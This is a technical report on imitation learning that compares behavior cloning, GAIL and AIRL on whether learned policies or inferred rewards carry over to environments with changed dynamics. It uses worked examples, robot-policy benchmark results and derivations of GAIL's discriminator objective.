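# GAIL, AIRL and behavior cloning under changed dynamics

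## Demonstrations, dynamics and two ways to carry behavior to a new environment

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, so nobody has to write a reward function, which is a numerical score for behavior. A demonstration is a recording of what the expert did in each situation. The expert may be a person driving a car or a simulated robot that already runs well. Behavior cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to fit a rule, called a policy, that maps each situation to the action the expert took there. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to infer a reward function under which the expert's behavior is optimal or nearly so, then trains a system to maximize that reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) both train a learner against a classifier that separates its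 behavior from the expert's. GAIL yields only a policy, while AIRL structures the classifier so that a reward can also be extracted from it.

Copying an expert's actions and inferring the expert's reward can produce the same behavior as long as the environment stays the same. If the walls of a maze move or a robot loses the use of two legs, a learner that inferred a reward may still reach the expert's goal where one that copied actions does not. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) states the usual expectation that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, whereas a reward can "in principle" transfer to unseen dynamics. Whether it transfers in practice depends on which reward the method inferred and how researchers use it after the change.

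### States, rewards and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The dynamics, or transition law, T(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′. The agent receives a reward r(s,a). A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

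The value V(s) is the discounted reward that a policy collects on average from s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

The advantage of action a in state s is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The occupancy measure of a policy, which is important for GAIL, is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair, (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a). The factor 1 − γ makes these frequencies add up to one.

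The equation for Q shows why copied behavior might fail when the dynamics T change. Q depends on T, and a good policy picks actions by their Q values, so a change in T can change the ranking of the actions even if r stays the same.

An agent that simply maximizes reward usually has one best action per state, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this choice does not vary smoothly with the reward or the dynamics. Much of the theory therefore assumes entropy-regularized optimality. At every step the agent earns a bonus of λ times the entropy (the randomness) of its action choice, and V and Q include the bonuses still to come. The optimal values then satisfy V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over actions, and the optimal policy is

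π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Better actions are more likely, but every action has some probability. A large λ makes the probabilities more even, and as λ goes to zero the expert chooses only the best actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the randomness as a model of an expert with bounded rationality. Rearranging the formula gives A(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), so anyone who knows the expert's action probabilities and λ also knows the expert's advantages in that environment. Recovering the reward from the advantages is harder, because an advantage combines the immediate reward with the value of the states that follow.

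### Two doors

An example with a single decision illustrates these quantities. State S is a room with a left door and a right door. In the source environment, where the expert gives its demonstrations, the left door leads to a goal state G. The agent receives a reward of 1 in G, one step after leaving S, and the episode ends. A wall blocks the right door, so an agent that goes right stays in S and receives 0. In the target environment, where the learner has to perform, the right door leads to G and the left door is blocked. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

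In the source, going left has an action value of 0.5, the reward of 1 discounted once. Going right leaves the agent where it was, so its action value is half of V(S). Putting both into the formula for V gives V(S) = 0.1 × log(exp(5) + exp(5V(S))), whose solution is V(S) = 0.508. This is slightly above 0.5 because of the bonus for randomness. Under the policy formula, the expert goes left 92% of the time.

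| Action in S | Source | Target | Q in source | Advantage in source | Expert's probability in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | leads to G | blocked | 0.500 | −0.008 | 92% |
| Right | blocked | leads to G | 0.254 | −0.254 | 8% |

By symmetry, an expert with the same reward would go right 92% of the time in the target, but a perfect copy of the source policy would still go left 92% of the time, into the wall. The copied policy's occupancy measure also changes. The pair (S, left) has an occupancy of 0.48 in the source and 0.85 in the target, where the policy keeps returning to S and trying to go left again. Occupancy depends on both the policy and the dynamics, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy in one environment is not guaranteed to match it in another.

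The example assumes that S is the same state in both environments, so the policy has no input that would reveal the swap. If the state included a picture of the doors, "take the open door" would also be a policy, and a learner could in principle copy it from an expert who had faced both layouts. Whether a moved wall counts as changed dynamics or as a new state therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state.

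### What can change between source and target

Moved walls, a damaged body and a heavier load all change the dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. Much of the research on generalization in imitation learning is about other kinds of change, and its results do not directly apply here.

When the starting point changes, the transition law and the goal stay the same, but the learner may reach states that the expert never visited, where a cloned policy can fail for lack of data. A change in appearance is mainly a perception problem. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) reports that methods trained on a single task fail to transfer when the color, shape, position or number of objects changes. Such a failure is weak evidence against copying in particular, since a reward function that takes the same images as input could just as easily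 be wrong about a recolored object.

A new goal, unlike new dynamics, changes the reward itself, so the old expert's reward is the wrong one to carry over. In practice, though, part of the reward can stay the same. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, describes using a learned reward for road type or safety to replan when the traveler has a new destination. This assumes that the traveler's preference for safe roads has not changed.

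Here "dynamics" means only the transition law. Formal treatments often let several things vary at once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) allows the new environment to have its own transition law, starting state and discount factor, and adds a limit on costs. Villin and colleagues count the distribution of starting states as part of the dynamics.

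### Two test protocols

Researchers test transfer in two ways. They can deploy a frozen policy, running the policy trained in the source environment in the target environment with no further learning. Or they can re-optimize, carrying over only the learned reward and using it to train or plan a new policy in the target.

The protocol usually depends on what the method produces. Villin and colleagues deploy one behavior cloning policy across all dynamics, but for the reward-learning methods they optimize a new policy for each dynamics they test. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) did much the same in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced AIRL. They optimized new policies in the changed environment on the rewards from AIRL and a related method, and transferred GAIL's policy directly.

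The usual comparison therefore varies two things at once. One learner transfers a reward and gets a chance to adapt to the new dynamics, which requires interaction with the new environment or knowledge of it, while the other transfers a policy and gets no such chance. In the two-door example, suppose an IRL method infers exactly the right reward, 1 in G and 0 in S. The policy it trains in the source goes left 92% of the time, the same as the clone, so it hits the wall equally often if it is frozen and moved to the target. The correct reward makes a difference only when it is used to choose actions under the new dynamics. Behavior cloning cannot take this step because it produces no reward to re-optimize.

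Under either protocol, the natural measure is suboptimality, which is how much less true reward the learner's policy earns in the target environment than the best policy there. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, so many of these experiments use artificial experts. Fu and colleagues, for example, trained their expert on a reward they had written and then hid that reward from the imitation methods. With a human expert, the researchers would have to guess the expert's goal before they could check whether the learner had achieved it.

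### Portable goal pursuit

In this report, portable goal pursuit, or goal pursuit that survives a change of environment, means that a learner reaches the same end as the expert by different actions after the dynamics change. An experiment can check whether a learner does this.

Both parts of the definition are necessary. If the old actions still work after the change, success is not evidence of adaptation, because a clone would succeed too. If the goal changes along with the actions, the learner has adapted to a different task from the expert's. The maze that Fu and colleagues used fits the definition well. In training, the agent must pass to the left of a wall to reach its target. At test time the opening is on the right, and repeating the old path leads into the wall. Their other test disables and shrinks the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that has learned to run forward.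 To keep moving forward, the ant must turn to face that way and crawl on its hind legs, a gait the expert never demonstrated.

Reaching G is too weak a criterion, however, because an agent that picks a door by coin flip reaches G after two tries on average, in both the source and the target, without pursuing any goal. The relevant evidence in the two-door case is the rise in the probability of going right from 8% to about 92%, which happens because the right door now leads to G.

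The definition also leaves open when the adaptation takes place. It covers both a policy that adjusts on arrival and one that needs a million practice steps in the target environment. These are very different abilities, which is a reason to name the protocol when reporting a success.

### Why a reward might travel better than a policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) makes the classic argument that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ..." (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

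In a maze, a reward can be more succinct than a policy, because the policy needs an entry for every cell while the reward may be a single number at the exit. The reward is also supposed to transfer better, since the policy's entries depend on where the walls were and the number at the exit does not. In the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A behavior-cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but that would give it little guidance at intersections the expert never visited. An IRL method could instead learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, which applies to streets outside the demonstrations. They add that the expert's policy may not suit a learner with a different body or capabilities.

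This is a good argument for wanting the expert's reward, but a weaker one for expecting to recover it. Ng and Russell's paper begins by characterizing the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Even the two-door expert fits more than one reward, and some of those rewards would favor the wrong door after the swap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the 2000 claim as the motivation for IRL and then ask whether it holds for the rewards that IRL recovers. For example, could a reward learned from one car in one city be used to train another car in another city?

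Economists recognized a similar problem in the 1970s. Forecasters fitted equations to past behavior, such as how much households spend out of a given income, and used them to predict the effect of a new government policy. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that the equations describe decision rules people had adopted under the old policy. Cao and colleagues quote the central step of his argument, that "optimal decision rules vary systematically" when the conditions relevant to the decision maker change. People re-optimize under the new policy, but the fitted equation still predicts their behavior under the old one. In imitation learning terms, the equation corresponds to a cloned policy, and the change in government policy corresponds to a change in dynamics.

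The Lucas critique supports modeling preferences instead of behavior, but it also sets a demanding standard for those preferences. Cao and colleagues conclude that a reward consistent with observed behavior is not enough to predict what agents will do in a changed environment, and that one may need the specific reward the agents face. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* applies the same standard to travel models, where a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference and not the congestion or opportunities of one city. For example, a traveler who avoids the ring road may dislike ring roads, or may dislike traffic jams in a city where the ring road is always jammed. Both rewards fit the recorded trips, but they imply different routes once the city widens the road.

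## Behavior cloning and what happens to a copied policy

Behavior cloning fits a policy to recordings of the expert without inferring the expert's reward, so only the policy can be transferred to a new environment.

### From recordings to a policy

Gammelli and colleagues break the procedure into four steps. The designer collects state-action pairs from the expert, chooses a model for the policy (such as a neural network), picks a loss that measures the gap between the model's actions and the expert's, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the loss small. With N recorded pairs, the maximum-likelihood version chooses the θ that maximizes

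(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i|s_i), summed over the recorded pairs.

Each term is the log probability the model gives to the expert's action, so training makes the recorded actions as probable as it can.

Suppose the two-door expert makes 1,000 decisions in S and goes left 920 times. A policy that goes left with probability p scores 0.92 log p + 0.08 log(1 − p) in that state, which is highest at p = 0.92. The best-fitting policy therefore reproduces the expert's frequencies, and more recordings only bring it closer to the expert's true probabilities.

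The transition law T does not appear in the objective. The dynamics shaped the data by determining which states the expert reached and which actions worked there, but training neither estimates T nor samples from it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that the method needs only state-action pairs. A designer can therefore run it on an old log file without risking a robot. However, the learner never observes the consequences of its own actions, and nothing in the objective requires it to represent that the left door led to G, which is what made "left" a good choice.

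### When the same action has a new effect

After the doors swap, the exact clone still goes left 92% of the time, so it needs about 13 tries on average to get through the right door. An expert optimizing for the new layout needs 1.1. The clone's discounted reward, excluding the bonus for randomness, drops from 0.48 in the source to 0.07 in the target. The best policy in the target always goes right and earns 0.5, so the clone's suboptimality is 0.43. The clone's remaining randomness helps, because a policy that always took its most probable action would go left forever and earn nothing.

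Unlimited data cannot fix this, because behavior cloning converges to this same policy as the data grows. Low error on held-out recordings from the source would not reveal the problem either, since it only measures agreement with the expert under the old dynamics. A check for unfamiliar situations would also miss it. Gammelli and colleagues describe methods in which the robot estimates its confidence and asks the expert for help when confidence is low, but S is the state with the most data, so the clone would be confident in the wrong action.

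### States the expert never visited

A clone can also fail when the dynamics stay the same. A small mistake takes it to a state outside the recordings, where another mistake is more likely. Sun and van der Schaar restate a 2011 result by Stéphane Ross and colleagues: if a clone errs at rate ε on the expert's own states, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε, because one early mistake may lead to mistakes at every later step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is on the order of 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

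In DAgger, the standard remedy, the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the learner is retrained on the larger dataset. This reduces the growth to Tε. Running DAgger in the source would not fix the problem of the swapped doors, because the expert would still label S with "left". Running it in the target would work, but only because the expert would be supplying new demonstrations there.

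### When a copied policy survives

A clone still works under changed dynamics if the best action stays the same. Suppose the left door now sticks and opens only half the time, while the right door stays blocked. Ignoring the bonus for randomness, the value of going left falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but going right is worth only 0.17. The copied preference for going left is therefore still correct, although the clone takes longer.

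A cloned policy can also succeed under changed dynamics if its observations show the error and the demonstrations contain the correction. For example, a robot arm lifting a heavier cup than the expert did might stop short of the shelf. If the camera shows the gap, and the expert responded to such gaps by moving up, the cloned policy moves up again. The two-door agent can't correct itself this way because after hitting the wall it is back in S, which looks the same as before.

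The remaining option is to collect demonstrations under many dynamics and give the policy its recent history as input. Suppose half the recordings come from each door layout, and each expert knows which door is open. A clone that sees only S learns to go left half the time. If the input also includes the previous attempt and its outcome, the first choice is still a coin flip, but an attempt at the left door that ends back in S occurs only where the left door is blocked. In that layout the experts go right 92% of the time, so the maximum-likelihood policy does the same after a failed left attempt. This clone gets through in about 1.5 tries on average in either layout, with no reward and no retraining.

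However, the recordings must contain failed attempts. If the experts always chose the open door, the data would not show what to do after hitting a wall, and a clone that hit one would be in a state the experts never visited.

### RIME: one policy for a range of dynamics

Demonstrations from several dynamics can help even a policy without memory, if some way of acting works under all of them. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) search for such a policy with an algorithm called RIME. The learner practices in the sampled environments, so RIME is not behavior cloning, but like behavior cloning it produces a policy rather than a reward to re-optimize later.

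The designer picks N settings, for example gravity at 50% and 150% of normal, and records an expert trained for each. For every combination of a practice environment i and an expert j, RIME trains a discriminator D_ij. Its output is near 1 for state-action pairs that look like expert j's and near 0 for pairs that look like the learner's in environment i. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The current policy collects state-action pairs in all N environments.
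2. Each discriminator D_ij learns to separate the learner's pairs in environment i from expert j's recordings, with a penalty that keeps training stable.
3. For each of the learner's pairs, the algorithm finds the expert it resembles least, which is the j with the largest log(1 − D_ij(s,a)). It then updates the policy to reduce the average of these worst cases, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for learning by trial and error.

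Chae and colleagues compare the learner's action probabilities with each expert's, state by state. They avoid matching occupancy measures because the usual justification does not hold with several environments. In one environment, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has recovered the expert's policy. In a mixture of environments, the equations that link occupancy measures to policies no longer have a unique solution.

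The state-by-state comparison requires the experts' actions in states that only the learner has visited. Chae and colleagues tried to obtain these actions by imitating each expert separately, with behavior cloning or a variant of GAIL, and querying the copies. In a test with a single environment, the learner mostly either reached the expert's level or failed completely. They attribute the failures to bad actions from the copies in states outside the recordings. The final algorithm instead uses the recorded state-action pairs directly. Correcting for the different state frequencies made almost no difference on most tasks.

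In simulation, a one-legged hopping robot trained this way at the two gravity settings averaged a return of 2,887 across the range between them, compared with 1,130 for a clone of the pooled recordings. RIME can find compromises such as a gait that is stable under both light and heavy gravity, but the two-door case has no good compromise. If the method weighted the two experts equally, it would produce a policy that chooses each door with equal probability, because a policy without memory cannot infer which door is open.

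### Large cloned robot policies under perturbation

The biggest copied policies today are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Developers train them largely by imitation, on datasets that can exceed 900,000 demonstrations. Most robustness tests of these models change the camera images or the robot's starting position, but not the physics.

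*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven factors in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks, including lighting, camera position and the robot's starting pose. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with changes to camera position and starting pose among the most harmful. Newer policies do much better, so these low figures are not a fixed limit on behavior cloning. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes and 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, without extra training on the variants.

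Part of the improvement can come from redefining actions so that the best action stays the same when the setup shifts. A policy that outputs movements in fixed room coordinates needs different numbers to reach for the same cup after such a shift. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) has the policy express its movements in a local frame that depends on what it observes. The gains on LIBERO-Plus were largest under the two perturbations that disturb this geometry, with success reaching 69.7% under camera changes and 66.0% under changes to the robot's starting pose.

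Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, trained two imitation models, ACT (from scratch) and π0.5 (a pretrained VLA model), on 100 unperturbed demonstrations for each of 28 simulated tasks. They tested 19 perturbations, with 200 episodes for each combination of task and perturbation. Of the physical changes, randomizing the objects' starting poses reduced success the most. Relative to unperturbed success, it cut ACT's success by 21.8% on one-arm tasks and 40.9% on two-arm tasks, and π0.5's by 12.9% and 51.4%. Enlarging the object the robot handles was harmless or even helpful, since a bigger banana is easier to scoop up with the same motion. Morgan and colleagues note that their simulator does not capture uncertain friction, so the benchmark gives little evidence about many of the changes that would alter the transition law.

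In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) changed the transition law by impairing one joint at a time on a simulated seven-joint arm. They locked the joint, limited its range or raised its friction, and ran two frozen VLA models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, on LIBERO. With a healthy arm, π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 95.8%. With one joint locked, their success rates fell to 48.4% and 42.3%, averaged over the seven joints.

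The table gives success rates for π0.5, alone and with an added correction module called J-PARC.

| Impaired joint | Locked: π0.5 alone | Locked: with J-PARC | Friction ×300: π0.5 alone | Friction ×300: with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
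| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Average | 48.4% | 55.2% | 55.1% | 59.2% |

The locked-joint scores are hard to interpret on their own, because some tasks may be impossible for any policy once a joint is fixed. The friction results are better evidence against the copied policies. Friction leaves every arm position reachable, and Jo and colleagues judge the tasks still feasible, yet average success fell by about 40 percentage points. But the comparison includes no policy trained for the damaged arm, so it doesn't show how much of the drop from healthy-arm performance a better policy could avoid. The high scores for joints 4 and 5 fit the idea that visual feedback lets a clone correct itself, but those joints may also matter little for the tasks.

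To isolate the effect of unfamiliar states, Jo and colleagues also ran the robot with a locked joint for some number of steps, then released the joint and let the policy finish under normal dynamics. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy recovered. Its commands had their old effects again after the release, so these failures came from where the fault had left the arm. In a real breakdown, the changed effects of commands and the unfamiliar states make each other worse.

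A version of π0.5 trained with an existing method to be robust to noisy commands scored 47.5% with locked joints, slightly below the ordinary model. Identifying the broken joint perfectly and recomputing each movement around it did not help either, and gave 46.8%.

J-PARC does better by inferring the fault from history. One network predicts from the last few joint movements which joint, if any, is impaired. A second network uses that information to adjust the movement commands of the original policy, which stays frozen. Jo and colleagues trained the second network on pairs of runs from the same starting state, one with a locked joint and one healthy. When the hand strayed too far from the healthy path, the network learned to steer it back. They trained only on locked joints, but J-PARC also raised average success under friction. On a real arm moving a bowl with one of two joints locked, π0.5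 failed every trial on its own and succeeded in most with J-PARC.

The module adapts through supervised learning, without an inferred reward. Its training target is the path the healthy arm would have taken, so it finds new commands that produce that path but has no training signal for finding a different path to the same goal.

### Copying compared with practice on a known reward

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared behavior cloning with PPO on indoor navigation in the Habitat simulator. The agent sees through a camera, receives the goal's position relative to itself, and can move forward, turn or stop. Both policies had the same network design and were trained in four buildings on 2,000 start-goal pairs per building. The clone learned from shortest paths computed by a planner. PPO learned by trial and error, with a reward for each reduction in walking distance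 to the goal, a bonus of 2.5 for arriving and a tiny penalty per step.

Song then tested the clone and PPO as frozen policies on pairs from training, new pairs in the same buildings, and 994 pairs in 14 new buildings. The measures were success rate and SPL, which also accounts for route length and reaches its maximum only when every route is the shortest possible. On pairs from training, the clone scored about 96% on both measures and beat PPO by 13% on SPL. PPO did better on both measures in both new conditions, and succeeded on 96.75% of new pairs in familiar buildings. With another 2,000 demonstrations per building, the clone nearly matched PPO on SPL but still had a much lower success rate.

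Song's explanation is that PPO can join pieces of earlier attempts, including failed ones, into new routes, while the clone reproduces the pattern of shortest paths. The experiment does not settle this, because PPO also visited far more states during training, including those that follow a wrong turn, while the clone's dataset of perfect routes contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. A comparison with DAgger would help separate the effect of optimizing a reward from the effect of wider experience.

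The study bears only indirectly on whether inferring a reward makes behavior portable, because Song gave PPO the reward rather than having a method infer it from the expert. That reward was also unusually informative. Computing it required the true map of each training building, and PPO failed completely without the distance term. The test also did not change the effect of an action in the way the swapped doors do, because the agent could see the walls in their new places.

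## GAIL and why its discriminator is not a portable goal

Song's PPO agent could practice in the training buildings, but only with a reward that someone had written. GAIL lets a learner practice without one. Ho and Ermon derived it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) as a shortcut through IRL. Many IRL algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward, and the reward they return still doesn't specify how to act. Ho and Ermon questioned why a learner should learn a reward at all if it only needs to behave like the expert.

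### From inferring a reward to matching occupancy

Ho and Ermon worked with costs, but the derivation is the same in terms of rewards. IRL looks for the reward r that minimizes

ψ(r) + max over π of [E_π(r) + H(π)] − E_expert(r).

Here E_π(r) is the discounted reward that policy π collects, H(π) is its discounted entropy, and ψ(r) is a regularizer, a penalty that favors some rewards over others. The terms other than ψ(r) measure how far the expert falls short of the best policy under r. IRL therefore picks a reward under which the expert is close to optimal, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that reward.

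A policy's discounted reward is, up to a constant factor, its occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a) times r(s,a), summed over all pairs. So the reward affects the comparison only through the difference between the learner's occupancy and the expert's. Ho and Ermon proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives the policy that minimizes d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π), where

d(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over r of [Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) r(s,a) − ψ(r)].

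Here d is the largest margin by which the expert can outscore the learner under any reward, after subtracting the penalty. An algorithm can reduce d directly, without first choosing a reward.

If ψ is constant, the learner must match the expert's occupancy exactly, since any mismatch would let some reward favor the expert by an unlimited margin. The inferred reward then assigns each state-action pair a value, and together these values hold the learner to the expert's frequencies in the source environment. Exact matching is impractical because a finite set of recordings misses most pairs, and the learner would have to avoid every missing pair. Earlier methods restricted r to weighted sums of hand-chosen features, but these methods can fail when no such sum explains the expert's behavior.

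GAIL's regularizer allows any reward that is positive everywhere, and its penalty is the average of r − log(1 − exp(−r)) over the expert's data. Writing the reward as r = −log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1, turns the penalty into −log D − log(1 − D). Substituting this into d cancels two terms and leaves

d = max over D of [E_expert log D + E_learner log(1 − D)].

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, called the discriminator, whose output D(s,a) is the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The best classifier is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). With that D, d equals (up to a constant) the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only when they are identical. GAIL minimizes this divergence minus λ times the policy's entropy.

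### One training iteration

GAIL uses one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator, and improves them in alternation. The expert's recordings stay fixed. One iteration has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the source environment and produces a batch of state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator takes a training step that raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's.
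3. Each of the learner's pairs receives the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is high when the pair looks like the expert's.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on these rewards. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy.

(Ho and Ermon label the data the other way around, with D high for the learner. Most later papers use the labels given here.)

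In the two-door example, the expert's occupancy in the source is 0.48 for going left in S and 0.04 for going right. The table shows the best possible discriminator against three learners.

| Learner goes left | D(S, left) | D(S, right) | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 92% (same as expert) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.63 |

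A learner that picks doors at random gets a higher reward for going left, so the update moves it toward the expert. A learner that goes left 98% of the time, more often than the expert does, gets a higher reward for going right, even though the right door is blocked. This correction in both directions makes GAIL a good imitator, but it also makes the reward depend on how the learner currently differs from the expert, not on how good an action is for reaching G.

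### What the three methods match

In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) described the main imitation methods in a common form, as minimizing a divergence between the learner and the expert. Two of these divergences are the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which average the log ratio between two distributions. The forward version averages over the expert's data and penalizes the learner for missing things the expert does. The reverse version averages over the learner's data and penalizes the learner for doing things the expert does not.

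| Method | What the learner matches | Divergence it minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| BC | The expert's action probabilities, in states the expert visited | Forward KL |
| GAIL | The expert's occupancy measure | Jensen–Shannon, minus an entropy bonus |
| AIRL | The expert's occupancy measure | Reverse KL |

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) classifies BC and GAIL the same way. The AIRL row is slightly simplified. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that AIRL's reward differs subtly from the reward the standard adversarial formula gives for reverse KL.

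Ignoring the entropy bonus, all three divergences are zero when the learner's policy equals the expert's. With enough data and successful training, the three methods therefore learn the same policy in the source environment, and their frozen policies would fail in the same way once the doors swap.

### What is left when training ends

GAIL training produces a discriminator and a policy fitted to the source environment. If the policy matches the expert, then ρ_π = ρ_E and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. Fu and colleagues argue that this makes the discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Every pair earns −log(0.5) ≈ 0.69, so if all episodes have the same length, every policy earns the same total.

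When episodes vary in length, a constant reward does affect behavior, because it favors longer or shorter episodes regardless of the expert's goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that −log(1 − D) is always positive, which can teach an agent to loop instead of finishing its task. In the two-door example, an agent retrained on a constant 0.69 earns 1.04 by going straight to G, where the episode ends, and 1.39 by staying in S forever, so it would choose the blocked door in either layout. Some implementations use log D instead, which is always negative. With the same constant discriminator, the agent would then end the episode as fast as possible by going to G in both layouts. This would look like perfect transfer, but it would come entirely from the rule that ends the episode at G, since the constant discriminator contains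 no information about the expert's goal.

Actual training runs do not settle at exactly 0.5. *C-GAIL* (2024) defines the desired end state as a perfect copy of the expert with D = 0.5 everywhere, and proves that GAIL's training dynamics do not converge to it. The entropy bonus offers one explanation. If every action earns the same reward, the bonus pushes the policy toward randomness until the discriminator can tell it from the expert again. A balance is possible only with D slightly off 0.5, and the small differences in D then form a reward for which the learner's policy is optimal in the source environment. This is a weak condition because many rewards satisfy it. Ho and Ermon also set the bonus to zero on all but one of their tasks, so most of their runs lacked even the small reward differences that the bonus produces.

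### Saving the discriminator earlier

A discriminator saved before it becomes uninformative still gives a reward that depends on the learner it was trained against at the time. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the best discriminator's log odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal log(ρ_E/ρ_π), where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy and ρ_π is the learner's.

Suppose the designer saves the discriminator that faced the random learner in the table and re-optimizes on it in the target. Going left earns a reward of 0.89 and leaves the agent in S, where it can collect 0.89 again, so the best policy is to walk into the blocked left door forever. The discriminator that faced the 98% learner rewards going right more. A new agent trained on it would walk into the wall in the source, where the expert's data came from. In the target, the agent would go through the open door, but only by luck.

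Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, found the same dependence in a real training run. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy from scratch on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, from clumsy to skilled. Early discriminators were better than later ones at recognizing the clumsy data as non-expert. The final discriminator gave the clumsy data a higher reward than the skilled data, so it would misguide a new policy from the start of training.

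Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. By the end of training, the discriminator has not been trained on a clumsy learner's behavior for a long time. Forgetting surely makes the problem worse, but the rewards in the two-door table reverse without it.

### What GAIL gains over cloning in the same environment

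GAIL needs fewer demonstrations than behavior cloning. Ho and Ermon compared the two on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true reward and used policy networks with two layers of 100 units. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns on four of the tasks, at the smallest dataset size they tested for each.

| Task | Demonstrations | BC | GAIL | Expert | GAIL's practice steps |
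|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 | 10 million |

On HalfCheetah, GAIL learned to run at expert level from about 200 recorded state-action pairs, while behavior cloning did worse than a random policy. GAIL needed 25 million steps of practice, which would take a physical robot two weeks of continuous movement at 20 actions per second. Ho and Ermon say this was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the expert from the true reward. On Reacher, behavior cloning did better than GAIL, which scored below a random policy when given four demonstrations.

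Practice in the environment probably helps GAIL by limiting the compounding errors that affect clones. When a GAIL learner drifts off course, it produces state-action pairs that the discriminator can score lower. To test whether the choice of divergence could explain the gain instead, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a variant of AIRL that minimizes forward KL, the same direction as cloning, but over the whole occupancy measure. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, it scored 7,924, against 8,043 for AIRL and −62 for cloning. Matching the expert's states therefore mattered far more than the direction of the divergence. The experiment did not include GAIL itself.

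These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, since today's cloned robot policies are far larger and start from pretrained models. They also kept the dynamics fixed, so they didn't test the effect of swapping doors. When Fu and colleagues later moved a frozen GAIL policy to changed environments, it did poorly.

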